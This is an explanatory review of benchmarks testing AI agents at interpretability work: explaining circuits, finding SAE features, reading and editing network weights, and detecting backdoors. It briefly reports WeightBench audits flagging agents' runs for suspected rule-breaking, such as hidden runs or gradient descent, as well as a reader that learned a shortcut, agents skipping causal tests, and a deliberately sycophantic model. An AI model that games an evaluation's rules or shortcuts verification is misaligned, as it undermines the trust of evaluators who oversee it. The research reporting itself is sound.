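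3. **Validate.** It replaced the MLP's output for an x with its output for a c, and then did the reverse. If the hypothesis was right, the model should have behaved as if the token itself had changed. The normalised effects were 0.97 and 0.99, close to a complete switch.

The agent accepted the hypothesis and moved on. If the test had refuted it, the agent would have proposed a new hypothesis, taking the rejected one into account. It gets up to three hypotheses per component and up to five attempts to run code at each stage, and it is instructed to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation. If no hypothesis passes, it keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation. HyVE shows the agent the five tags only after it has finished every component, so that the tags don't influence its hypotheses.

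The attention head is harder to explain. One description from the agent said that L1H2 attends preferentially to the x positions and turns them into a running fraction. In fact, the head attends equally to every position so far. Its output at position t is

Σᵢ Aₜᵢ bᵢ

where bᵢ is the MLP's mark (1 for x, 0 otherwise) and Aₜᵢ is the attention weight on position i. With equal weights of 1/t, this sum is the fraction of x tokens. For c, x, a, it gives (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3. A head that attended only to x positions would put all its weight on the second token and output 1, and it would do the same for any sequence containing an x. Khan and colleagues scored the description as partially correct, because it had the right overall role and the wrong mechanism.

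The agent's experiment for this head couldn't have revealed the mistake. The agent planned to replace the head's output with its average value and measure how the effect varied with the running fraction. That would show that the model needs the head to compute the fraction, but it wouldn't distinguish equal attention from attention that favours x. The head's attention pattern would have shown which was correct.

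### The scores

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on all 84 circuits with four language models. A program checked the tags, and two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the descriptions. The judges scored each component's description as wrong (0), partially correct (0.5) or correct (1), and the description of the whole task as wrong or correct. Khan and colleagues used the lower of the two judges' scores.

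| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag accuracy | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Description quality | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task accuracy | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Share of code calls that ran | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Two of the models judged their own answers, but this doesn't seem to have affected the ranking much. Both judges ranked the four models in the same order on task accuracy. On a sample of ten tasks, the judges' scores also agreed well with those of two human raters who didn't know which model had written what. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76 for descriptions and 0.80 for tasks.

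Tag accuracy is the least informative of these scores, because an agent could get about 0.64 from the component type alone. The best result was 0.79, and Qwen scored 0.67 even though its descriptions were mostly poor.

Task accuracy has a different weakness, because an agent can sometimes work out the task from the input-output examples without understanding the circuit. HyVE's final prompt includes an instruction to go with the examples if they conflict with the mechanism the agent has found. Gemini's eight-point lead in task accuracy is therefore not strong evidence that it explains circuits better. On component descriptions, the most direct test of this, Gemini and Claude were practically tied at just under 0.6.

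There is no human score to compare these numbers with. The people who wrote the answer key could read the RASP program, whereas the agent had to infer each component's role from experiments. An expert in the agent's position would presumably make some mistakes too, so AgenticInterpBench measures how far the agent is from a perfect answer rather than the interpretability gap.

The scores are also old, since the four language models date from early 2026 or before, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer ones. Later tests of AI agents have used different tasks, such as finding SAE features in *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) and reading a network's input layers in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Current agents would probably do better, but nobody has shown by how much. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to a rerun, since the whole benchmark cost about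 $34 with Gemini and $148 with Claude.

### Where the loop breaks

Khan and colleagues examined each step of the loop separately, using 17 components from ten tasks. Most of the agents had little trouble forming hypotheses. One of the researchers rated whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations, and it fully did in 16 of the 17 cases for each of GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, but in only seven for Qwen. Qwen tended to make a valid but general observation and then add unsupported details.

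The agents had more trouble designing a test. Two raters scored each plan from 0 to 2 according to whether the experiment could support or refute the hypothesis, and the lower score counted. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. The raters often disagreed (kappa = 0.37), so the small differences may not mean much. But LLM judges ranked the four models in the same order when they scored every plan in the benchmark.

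One of the weaker plans was for an MLP that checks each token against a list, in a circuit that flags spam keywords. The agent wrongly hypothesised that this MLP detects position-specific patterns by aggregating features from earlier tokens. It planned to patch the MLP's activations at the spam positions, knock out one neuron and see whether performance dropped. Performance would probably drop if the MLP mattered to the task in almost any way, so the agent could have counted a drop as support for its hypothesis.

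GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans but often couldn't carry them out. Only 52% of its code calls ran without an error, compared with 93% of Claude's. Common errors across the four models included getting array shapes wrong, misusing library functions, and miscounting positions because of the special token at the start of each sequence. An agent can retry after an error, but GPT-5.4 still left more components without a supported hypothesis than Claude or Gemini did.

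These are ordinary programming mistakes, and Khan and colleagues think better helper software would prevent many of them. Newer models may also make fewer. It is less clear that better programming would help with Claude's main weakness, since an experiment can run without errors and still test the wrong thing. Khan and colleagues don't report combining GPT-5.4's plans with Claude's code, which would have directly tested how much planning and coding each limit the agents.

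### How much the testing adds

Khan and colleagues reran the full benchmark without the observation stage, and then without the validation stage, to see what each stage contributes. Task accuracy fell in every case.

| Task accuracy | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HyVE | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| No observation | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
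| No validation | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.24 |

Removing validation lowered Gemini's score by 14 points and Claude's by 10, but GPT-5.4's by only 3. This fits the idea that GPT-5.4 benefited little from its good plans because so much of its code failed. The scores for tags and descriptions also fell in 14 of 16 comparisons, usually by less than ten points.

The drops are fairly small. Claude's description quality was 0.58 with causal tests and 0.51 without them, so most of its score came from observing the component and making a sensible guess. Khan and colleagues still think nobody should accept an explanation without a causal test, even if it turns out to be correct. The benchmark can't enforce this, because it gives a lucky guess the same credit as a well-tested explanation.

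An agent that can choose its own procedure often skips the test. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code the same information as HyVE on 31 of the tasks, but didn't impose the observe, hypothesise and validate stages. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a task accuracy of 0.77, but HyVE did better on tags and descriptions.

The researchers read through Claude Code's work and found that it had made a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. This was not apparent from task accuracy.

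HyVE's fixed stages therefore make causal testing much more consistent, though somewhat less flexible. The comparison is less informative about what coding agents can do, because an agent told to support every claim with an intervention might have run many more interventions.

### Addition in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit from Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta that wasn't built around a known explanation. Mamidanna and colleagues had identified this circuit, which completes prompts of the form "A+B+C=", in 2025. Mamidanna and colleagues' paper came out after the reported training cutoffs of the models being tested, so those models are less likely to have memorised its findings.

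The published work described the circuit as a whole but not the role of each component. Khan and colleagues worked out these roles with their own experiments on 99 sums that the model gets right. They chose ten components, deliberately including four that look important but aren't needed.

| Component | Reference role | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Head L16H21 | Carries A to the final token | 19% |
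| Head L15H13 | Carries B to the final token | 37% |
| Head L15H3 | Carries C to the final token | 75% |
| Head L15H31 | Backup for C | 98% |
| Head L16H1 | Second backup for C | No drop |
| MLP in layer 20 | Builds features for the arithmetic | 74% |
| MLP in layer 29 | Looks answer-related, not needed | 100% |
| MLP in layer 31 | Looks answer-related, not needed | 99% |
| Head L26H3 | Looks answer-related, not needed | 100% |
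| Head L28H18 | Looks answer-related, not needed | 100% |

The backups work like the Backup Name Movers in IOI. Removing L15H3 leaves accuracy at 75%. Removing L15H31 as well lowers it to 41%, and removing all three heads lowers it to 12%.

HyVE handled one of these backups well when run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent saw that L16H1 attends mostly to C and hypothesised that it was a main route for that number. When removing the head didn't change accuracy, the agent rejected the hypothesis. It then proposed that L16H1 was a backup that matters only when the two other C heads are missing, removed all three together, and saw a large drop in accuracy. The loop worked as intended, because the failed test led to a better explanation and a more suitable experiment.

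Three people rated the descriptions, and the majority rating counted.

| | Correct | Partially correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best task accuracy on the benchmark but was by far the worst at explaining the parts of a circuit. Khan and colleagues found that it often treated a signal that correlates with the answer as evidence that a component produces the answer. Such signals can be misleading. For example, applying the logit lens to the output of the layer 31 MLP puts the correct sum among the top five tokens on 57% of prompts, yet the model is almost as accurate without that MLP.

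An agent has little chance to make this mistake on the benchmark. InterpBench trains its models so that only the circuit's components contribute, and the agent has to explain only those components, so it is usually right to assume that a signal it sees there matters. Knowing the overall task doesn't help in Llama either, because the model is obviously adding and the ratings cover only the components' roles.

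The four unneeded components account for at most four of Gemini's seven wrong descriptions, so at least three were for the heads that carry the numbers, their backups or the MLP in layer 20. Khan and colleagues mention that Gemini also over-interpreted positional signals, which may account for some of these.

HyVE's prompt might have contributed. The standard version includes the claim that researchers have identified every listed component as causally relevant to the task, which isn't true of four of the components in this test. If Khan and colleagues kept that claim, an agent that believed it would have looked for roles that didn't exist. But Claude and GPT-5.4 mostly avoided the mistake in the same test.

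Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the three models in general, but they do show that a high score on AgenticInterpBench doesn't guarantee good explanations of an ordinary model. This matters because the circuits relevant to safety will be in ordinary models.

### An agent trained to find circuits

HyVE has to be given the circuit. Algorithms that find circuits, such as ACDC, start from scratch with every new behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead trained an agent to get better at localisation with practice. The agent is a small neural network rather than a language model, and it doesn't explain what any component does.

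MechRL works on GPT-2 small. It first uses a version of attribution patching to cut the model's connections down to 3,000 candidates. The agent then removes connections in batches of 1, 3, 10 or 30, or removes all of one component's remaining outgoing connections, until it decides to stop. After each removal, the system runs the model to measure the circuit's faithfulness, f. Here, f is 1 if the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's and 0 if they are no closer than an empty circuit's.

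The reward for each cut is the change in

Φ = (1 − k/3000) − 5 × max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of connections left and τ is the target faithfulness. Removing 30 connections adds 0.01 to Φ. Once f is below the target, a further fall of only 0.002 cancels that gain, so the agent learns to keep cutting only while the circuit still works.

Khadka trained one agent on 12 behaviours: four variants each of IOI, the Greater-Than task and a task about documenting Python functions. Khadka then tested it on seven new behaviours without further training. Faithfulness was 0.997 on choosing a gendered pronoun but only 0.826 on a simple syllogism. After brief extra training on each new behaviour, faithfulness ranged from 0.89 to nearly 1, with circuits of 290 to 700 connections. Agents that started from random weights and trained for more than twice as long mostly produced larger circuits, so some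 of what the agent learned in its original training carried over to the new behaviours.

For the six new behaviours with published circuits, the circuits MechRL found without the extra training included 42 of the 44 components that human researchers had named. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit with several hundred connections can include a large share of GPT-2 small's 156 components.

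The older algorithms are still better in practice. ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of ten behaviours, often by a wide margin. For IOI, it kept 211 connections, compared with MechRL's 1,123. MechRL needs about 2,500 runs of the model per behaviour, while ACDC averaged about 8,300. But training MechRL took around 600,000 runs, so it would have to handle about a hundred behaviours before it used fewer runs in total than ACDC. With the extra training, which takes about 40,000 runs per behaviour, it would always use more. Khadka acknowledges that other methods use less compute or find smaller circuits, and presents MechRL as evidence that an agent can learn localisation as a general skill.

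Connecting a localiser like MechRL to an explainer like HyVE would be a step towards automating the whole process, but it would make the explainer's job harder. The circuits in AgenticInterpBench have at most ten components, all of which belong there. MechRL returns hundreds of connections, probably including many that aren't needed. An explainer would have to recognise the unneeded ones instead of inventing roles for them, as Gemini seems to have done in Llama.

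## How well can AI agents find features and read weights?

AI agents are good at finding features that respond to a given concept, and the best ones can pick out important parts of a small network from its weights alone. They are much worse at choosing features that change what a model writes. In a recent test, Claude models did no better than chance at judging whether an edit to a network was impossible or just difficult.

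HyVE starts with a component and works out what it does. Researchers often start instead with a concept, such as deception, and want to know where a model represents it.

### Searching for a feature

Language models usually label an SAE feature by reading the texts that activate it and proposing a description. Newer agents also run experiments to refine the label. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, the agent instead receives a concept, such as "Portuguese", and has to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in an SAE.

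The model under study is Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 9-billion-parameter language model from Google, and the SAEs cover two of its layers. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts (three appear at both layers), including cats, gardening advice, tax filing, clinical symptoms and several languages. Each of ten agents attempted every task three times.

An agent searches for features by writing its own texts, up to 64 per request. The search tool returns either the most active features on those texts or the activations of particular features for comparison. The agent can't see the texts used for scoring, and it can't steer Gemma with a candidate feature before submitting it.

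Each task has a reference feature, called Expert, from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. For "cat", the researchers used the site's steering example. For most of the other concepts, they used a dozen texts to find candidates and then checked them on the scoring texts. The Expert scores don't show how well a person would do under the agents' conditions, because the researchers could see the scoring texts when they chose these features.

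### The three scores

The Rank score measures how prominent a feature is. For each text that expresses the concept, the evaluation ranks every feature in the SAE by how active it is, with 1 as the most active, and then averages the ranks over the texts. If r is this average for the agent's feature and r_E is the average for Expert,

Rank = 100 × 2r_E / (r + r_E)

A score of 100 means that the feature is as prominent as Expert, and the maximum is 200.

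Selectivity measures whether the feature responds to the concept and not to similar things. The Portuguese task has eight Portuguese sentences and twelve controls, including Spanish sentences and English sentences about Portuguese. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen Portuguese sentence activates the feature more than a randomly chosen control does, counting ties as half. The score is

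Selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

so a feature that does no better than chance gets 0.

Steering measures whether the feature affects what Gemma writes. The evaluation steers Gemma with the feature as the model answers 20 ordinary requests, such as explaining gravity to a ten-year-old. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, rates how strongly the concept appears in each answer, from 0 to 4. It also rates answers written without steering and answers steered in a random direction of the same size. If T is the average rating,

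Steering = 100 × max(0, (T_feature − max(T_unsteered, T_random)) / 4)

The overall score is the average of the three. Four agents' choices in one round of the Portuguese task show how much the scores can differ.

| Feature chosen by | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (same feature as Expert) | 100 | 100 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 100 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 91.7 | 84.4 |
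| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1 | 41.7 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, first asked for the 80 most active features on eight Portuguese passages, but the feature it finally chose wasn't on any of those lists. Sol then widened the search to the top 500 and compared the more promising candidates on new texts. One candidate had an activation of 33.83 on a Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings but 0 on a Portuguese request to book a restaurant table. The feature Sol chose was active on both, at 7.04 and 6.62.

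Sol's feature was also inactive on an English passage about the Portuguese language. The Expert feature activated at 33.67 on that passage, more strongly than on the Portuguese passage about Sundays (20.96). Choosing another feature was reasonable on this evidence. Sol's feature separated the scoring texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the Expert feature.

Sol's overall score was still only 64.2, compared with 95 for Expert, because its Rank score was low. Its feature had an average rank of 642.6 on Portuguese texts and Expert's had 13, which gives a Rank score of 200 × 13 / 655.6, or about 4. Sol's feature was weak but still did the other two jobs, so a low Rank score doesn't always mean the choice was bad.

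Three other agents submitted the Sunday-morning feature, which had no effect on Gemma's language. In that round, only three of the ten agents chose a feature that made Gemma write in Portuguese.

### Finding correlates and finding causes

Averaged over all 20 tasks, the agents came close to Expert on selectivity but not on steering.

| | Best agent | Best agent's score | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
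| Rank | Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 100 |
| Selectivity | Kimi K3 | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Steering | Grok 4.6 | 31.47 | 57.75 |
| Overall | Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 85.56 |

*SAEScientist-Bench* attributes the low steering scores to the difference between correlation and cause. A feature can be active whenever a text is about tax without much influence on whether the model writes about tax. That is probably part of the explanation, but the agents had no way to check a feature's influence, because their only tool measured activations.

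Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the agents being unable to try steering before submitting. Grok 4.6 made three attempts at each task, often choosing different features. Keeping only the feature that steered best on each task would have raised its average from 31.47 to 46.00. That estimate is slightly optimistic because it uses the final score to choose the feature, but it suggests that an agent able to test steering would do noticeably better. However, like the agents, the researchers seem to have checked most of the Expert features using activations, so the agents could have chosen better features with the kind of evidence they had.

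Agents can also beat Expert on steering. On the real-estate task, Expert scored 39.4, while the feature that Sol and Grok both chose scored 90.0 and Kimi K3's scored 94.4. But the judge marked 32.5% of the answers steered by Sol and Grok's feature as degenerate, meaning broken or severely repetitive, and 52.5% of those steered by Kimi's. The steering score doesn't account for this, so a feature can score well by making the model talk about houses even if everything else about its answers gets worse.

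For the clinical-symptoms task, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, chose a feature that the researchers then used to steer Gemma. They prompted the steered model for a two-sentence self-introduction, and the output described a 32-year-old man with hypertension and type 2 diabetes.

The evaluation also tunes the steering strength for each of the agents' alternative features on five practice prompts, mainly to avoid degenerate answers, while each Expert feature keeps a fixed strength. It isn't clear which side this favours overall, but it makes small differences in steering less meaningful.

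### How agents misread their results

Agents made some of their worst choices after running good experiments. In the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote a passage about going to a bakery and translated it into Spanish and English, which is a sensible way to separate language from topic. It then submitted a feature that had activated more strongly on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), even though this result showed that the feature was not specific to Portuguese.

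GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when looking for a clinical symptoms feature. It tested its candidates on text about hospital administration, drug mechanisms and a customer complaint, and rejected several for good reasons. Its final choice still activated at 70.25 on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms, which GLM-5.2 called negligible in its report. The feature probably responds to the format of medical notes, which would also explain Gemma's unusual introduction.

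Agents can also use this kind of test well. While looking for a cat feature, Opus 5 found a candidate that activated at 32.92 on a sentence about a cat. It then tried "Copycat killer" (44.00) and "Catalytic converter" (24.54), and concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat". The Expert feature activated at 1.27 and 0 on those phrases, and Opus 5 chose it instead.

Searching more didn't reliably lead to better choices. Kimi K3 had the best overall score after writing an average of 39 texts and testing 32 features per task. Opus 5 wrote 78 texts and tested 80 features, and Sol wrote 115 texts but tested only 20 features. The agents were also inconsistent, choosing the same feature in all three attempts on only 20% to 55% of tasks, depending on the agent.

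As with HyVE and Claude Code, agents with similar results could differ in how much they tested. Opus 5 chose Expert in 25 of its 60 attempts and Claude Sonnet 5 in 24. In 21 of Sonnet's other attempts, Expert appeared in its search results but Sonnet never tested it directly. Opus failed this way only five times, but in 27 attempts it tested Expert and then chose something else.

### Reading a network from its weights

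All of these agents could run the model on text. In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model works directly on another network's weights. It might describe what the network does, repair it or write a new network from scratch, all without gradient descent, the standard training method. Takehi and colleagues at MIT introduced the term in a blog post reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do all three. Most of their results come from one to four attempts, and they reported no controls.

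In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5 and wrote down the grading rules before each experiment. In the experiment closest to circuit tracing, Claude had to find induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. It depends on a previous-token head, which adds information to each position about the token just before it.

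Kundu trained three small character-level language models on Python code, English, and Japanese written in Roman letters. Each had 24 attention heads. Kundu then removed the input and output layers, so the remaining 7.1 million weights didn't reveal which character was which. Claude received these weights in a Python sandbox, where it could do any calculation on them but couldn't run the network.

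To make the answer key, Kundu ran the complete models on random strings of characters, with each string written twice in a row. A head counted as an induction head if it directed at least 0.3 of its attention from a character in the second copy to the character that followed it in the first copy. Each model had exactly one such head.

Claude named it in all 15 runs. In every run, the heads Claude named all had higher measured scores than the heads it left out. Its main error was naming too many heads. For the Python model, it always listed four, although three of them scored below 0.2.

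Claude found the heads by multiplying QK and OV matrices across layers and looking for pairs that fitted the induction pattern, using random matrices for comparison. Elhage and colleagues developed this kind of analysis, and Kundu's prompt didn't suggest it. Claude was less successful with previous-token heads. It never found the strongest one in the Python model, which was in the third layer, because it had decided that such heads must be in the first.

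This is good evidence that an agent can apply an established method to a network it has never seen. But induction heads are among the best-understood parts of transformers, so finding them is easier than explaining a component that nobody has described.

### Structure without meaning

In the same experiment, Claude also had to identify the language each model had learned. It answered "English" all 15 times. Its estimates of the number of distinct characters were a useful clue, because they were much higher for the Python model (about 75 to 100) than for the other two (26 to 38), but Claude explained the difference away.

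Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found the same pattern in image networks. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of networks with about 125,000 parameters, as plain text and without any tools. One network classified satellite images into six kinds of land cover with 99.57% accuracy. Claude correctly worked out that a green-sensitive feature favoured output 4, which was for trees, but it called that output "frog", apparently because it assumed the network was trained on CIFAR-10, a popular dataset of small photos of animals and vehicles.

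Ahmed also took a network that really was trained on CIFAR-10 and reordered its outputs. Claude found the group of four vehicle outputs in their new positions, which required reading the weights. It then named the classes in the dataset's usual order, and all nine of the class pairs it interpreted were wrong. Ahmed ran most of these tests only once. Following 125,000 weights by hand may also be impossible for any reader, so the results mainly show what Claude does without a calculator.

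Claude did better on a question closer to alignment. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of small Gemma models, making one model in each pair sycophantic, so that it always agreed with the user's suggested answer. Claude identified the sycophantic model from the weights alone in six of six runs. This is weaker evidence than six independent successes, because there were only three pairs, and someone guessing once per pair would get all three right one time in eight.

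Claude also had to say where in the network the difference was. When it had only the weights, it named late heads that seemed to copy answer labels. None of them passed Kundu's test, which checked whether a head attended much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. When Claude could also look at attention patterns on its own prompts, it named different heads, and they passed in all six runs. The test doesn't rule out the earlier answers, because those were claims about what the heads copy, and Kundu didn't test them by ablation. But someone trying to repair the model would have had much better reason to trust the later answers.

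### When a predictor ignores the weights

A system can appear to read weights while ignoring them. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, ran into this while training a 3-billion-parameter language model to read other networks. The networks were one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters that sorted inputs into ten classes. In one experiment, the reader received a residual-stream vector h and an MLP layer's weights, and had to predict the result after the MLP:

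h_out = h + W₂ · GELU(W₁h)

W₁ and W₂ are the layer's weight matrices, and GELU is a simple non-linear function. The reader's accuracy rose to 45% and then plateaued. Guessing among ten classes would give about 10%, so 45% could easily be mistaken for partial success at reading the MLP.

But a classifier that saw only h, without the MLP's weights, scored 45.1%. The residual connection adds h to the MLP's output, so h alone often determines the answer. If class 3 leads by 2.0 in h and the MLP reduces that lead by only 0.5, a reader that looks only at h still gets the right class. The reader had learned this shortcut and wasn't really using the weight matrices.

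Kabra and colleagues solved the problem by splitting up the computation. The reader made five passes, each predicting the product of one weight matrix and one vector, and it couldn't get the product right by copying the vector. Ordinary code handled the steps in between, such as the residual connections and non-linear functions. They trained the reader first on random matrices and then on a constant supply of new networks, so it couldn't memorise them. The reader reached 99% accuracy on unseen networks.

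The result shows that a language model can learn to multiply by weights it is given, which a computer can already do easily. It doesn't show that the model can follow a computation through a network, because the code did that part. The comparison with h alone is more generally useful, because any test of whether an agent understands a component should include a baseline without access to that component.

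The same team trained a reader to spot backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The training networks had harmless abnormalities, such as dead neurons, but no backdoors. The reader's AUROC was 0.93 on the simplest type of backdoor and 0.81 across four types. At a threshold that caught 94% of the simplest type, it also flagged 20% of the clean networks. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the reader detects statistical signs of a backdoor but doesn't identify the mechanism.

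Surprisingly, starting the backdoor detector from the reader that had learned to simulate networks lowered the AUROC across the four types from 0.81 to 0.73. Detection improved on the straightforward type but was close to chance on two others. So learning one weight-reading skill didn't reliably help with another, even in the same language model and on the same kind of tiny network.

### WeightBench

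*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested weight-space programming more systematically, with 42 tasks on networks of 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. Agents can analyse the weights with code, but they can't freely run the network, because they might otherwise find a working edit by trial and error. The software counts every permitted run and checks the agent's calculations for hidden runs.

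The tasks fall into five tracks. In the reading track, agents must identify what a small network was trained to do, find induction heads, or work out what a model learned from a round of fine-tuning, all without running anything. In the other four, they must repair a faulty network, write one from scratch, compress one without data, or recognise that a requested edit is impossible.

The score for a task is

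S = G × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c)

G is how well the agent did the task, from 0 to 1, and D is the damage to the network's other abilities. A 10-point loss in those other abilities reduces the score by 20%. The remaining terms are small penalties for large edits (u) and for using up the permitted runs (c). Reading tasks involve no edits or runs, so their score is essentially accuracy.

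| Track | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.928 | 0.744 | 0.656 | 0.671 | 0.470 |
| Repairing | 0.571 (9 of 13 tasks) | 0.404 | 0.381 | 0.300 | 0.187 |
| Writing | 0.863 | 0.829 | 0.569 | 0.369 | 0.000 |
| Compressing | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.225 | 0.177 | 0.238 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.260 | 0.492 | 0.500 | 0.491 | 0.181 |

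Agents are clearly best at reading and writing small networks. The exact numbers are less certain because all runs used one random seed and one difficulty level, with two attempts per task for the Claude models and one for the others. A difference of a few points between two models could easily disappear in a rerun.

The handling of suspected cheating makes the scores more uncertain. An automatic audit flags runs that seem to break the rules, for example by using gradient descent. Flagged runs score zero until a person reviews them, and nobody had reviewed any when the results came out. The audit flagged 11 of Opus's 77 runs, 7 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 38 and 13 of DeepSeek's 42, but only one of Sonnet's 77. The scores are therefore lower bounds, though they may not be far too low, since the audit never flagged an honest run in 90 trials with scripted agents.

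GPT-6.1 Sol also skipped four repair tasks, in which a language model gets stuck in loops while reasoning, because they needed too much computing time. These tasks were hard, with Opus scoring above zero on three, Sonnet on one, and Haiku and DeepSeek on none. The published averages imply that Opus scored about 0.46 on the nine repair tasks Sol attempted, so Sol's lead on the same tasks is smaller than the table suggests.

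Agents seem to repair a model much better when they can run it. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, that usually repeated itself until it ran out of space. Claude could try its edits on 640 practice problems. It raised the model's score on 500 maths problems from 6.7% to 51.4%, mainly by suppressing the word "Wait", which started most of the loops, and by making the model's choice of words more random. The added randomness alone raised the score to 22.1%. Takehi and colleagues reported that Astra had removed an internal cause of the looping. Claude didn't do that, but it could see that its edit worked.

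### Knowing when an edit is impossible

The track on impossible edits tests whether an agent attempts the edits that could work and refuses the ones that couldn't, a judgement that researchers need to make all the time. Sometimes a network fails at a task even though it has the skill. For example, a model stuck in a loop may be able to solve a maths problem once the loop is gone. In other cases the network never learned the skill it needs, and Marasini and colleagues treat edits to fix those failures as impossible.

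The three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on every task in this track, about the same as guessing. The larger models were no better than the smallest, although they were much better at writing networks. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the best reading score, scored only 0.260 here. With five tasks and one attempt at each, a couple of flagged or unfinished runs could explain that score, so the model may not be worse than chance at the judgement itself.

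The restriction on running the network probably makes this track harder than it would be in ordinary research. Someone checking whether a model had a hidden maths skill would usually start by giving it maths problems. Marasini and colleagues haven't shown that agents would still fail if they could do that. They also note that the reference solutions for 21 of the 42 tasks used information that agents don't get, so nobody has shown that those tasks can be solved with the agents' tools.

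Even so, it matters that better weight reading didn't bring better judgement about what was possible. An agent that assumes every request is achievable can spend its whole budget on an edit that can't work, or submit one that does nothing useful. Until agents get better at judging this, a person has to decide which problems are worth giving them and when they should stop.

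## Do the scores show investigation, or recall and guessing?

Scores on published circuits can't reliably distinguish an agent that investigated a circuit from one that remembered or guessed the answer. Haklay and colleagues built an agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and found that its answers looked competitive with those of human experts, but that a simpler system that used the same language model and designed no experiments did about as well.

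### Grading an agent against published work

Haklay and colleagues started with what they call replication-based evaluation. They gave the agent a circuit that people had already explained, then compared the agent's explanation with the published one.

Like HyVE, the agent received one component at a time, along with example prompts, the token position to study, and some initial logit-lens and attention results. In each round, it analysed the latest results, proposed two to five hypotheses, and requested experiments to choose between them. It could look at attention patterns, apply the logit lens, patch in an activation from another prompt, and write new prompts. Its instructions required patching. Once the agent had explained every component, the system sorted the components into groups with a shared function.

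The simpler system, the one-shot baseline, saw experimental results but couldn't ask for more or revise its first answer.

The test covered six circuits from earlier papers.

| Task | Model | What the model has to produce | Groups in the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The name of the person who receives something | 6 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | The same | 7 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | An end year later than the start year | 2 |
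| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | The last letter of a three-letter acronym | 3 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 XL | The colour of one object from a list | 3 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | The object in a particular box | 4 |

Haklay and colleagues used three metrics, with GPT-5 as the judge. Two matter for the later experiments. Component functionality accuracy measures how well the agent's descriptions of individual components agree with the published ones. Component assignment accuracy measures how well the agent's groups of components match the published ones.

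There are two plausible reasons why the agent didn't beat the baseline. The initial results may already contain most of the answer, leaving little for further experiments to add. Or the experiments may add something that the metrics don't reward.

A LessWrong post, *automating interpretability with agents 2*, reports a similar result for SAE features. Its agent could test hypotheses and steer the model, but it only matched the scores of Delphi, a fixed pipeline that labels features from the texts that activate them. Human experts with a full set of tools scored lower than both. The experts may have been bad at the task, but their lower scores are also a reason to doubt that the score measures what experts try to achieve.

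### Errors in the answer key

Replication-based evaluation depends on the published explanation being correct, and some of the published labels are doubtful. Haklay and colleagues checked one "previous-token" head and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 examples. An agent that noticed this and gave a different, correct description of the head could lose marks.

The entity-tracking circuit has a bigger problem. Its prompts list the contents of several boxes, followed by a query about one box. The published account classifies 40 attention heads as value fetchers, which are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it to the final position. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples.

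Only 12 of the heads attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples. One of the others, L24H5, did so in 17%. When the logit lens was applied to its output, the top prediction was a wrong object from the prompt 66% of the time. Replacing its value with one from another prompt raised the probability of the correct object by at least one percentage point in 18% of cases, so the head sometimes made the correct object less likely.

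These results don't refute the published circuit, because forty heads can together retrieve an object even if many contribute little and a few interfere. But a description of what the group does may be a poor answer key for what individual heads do.

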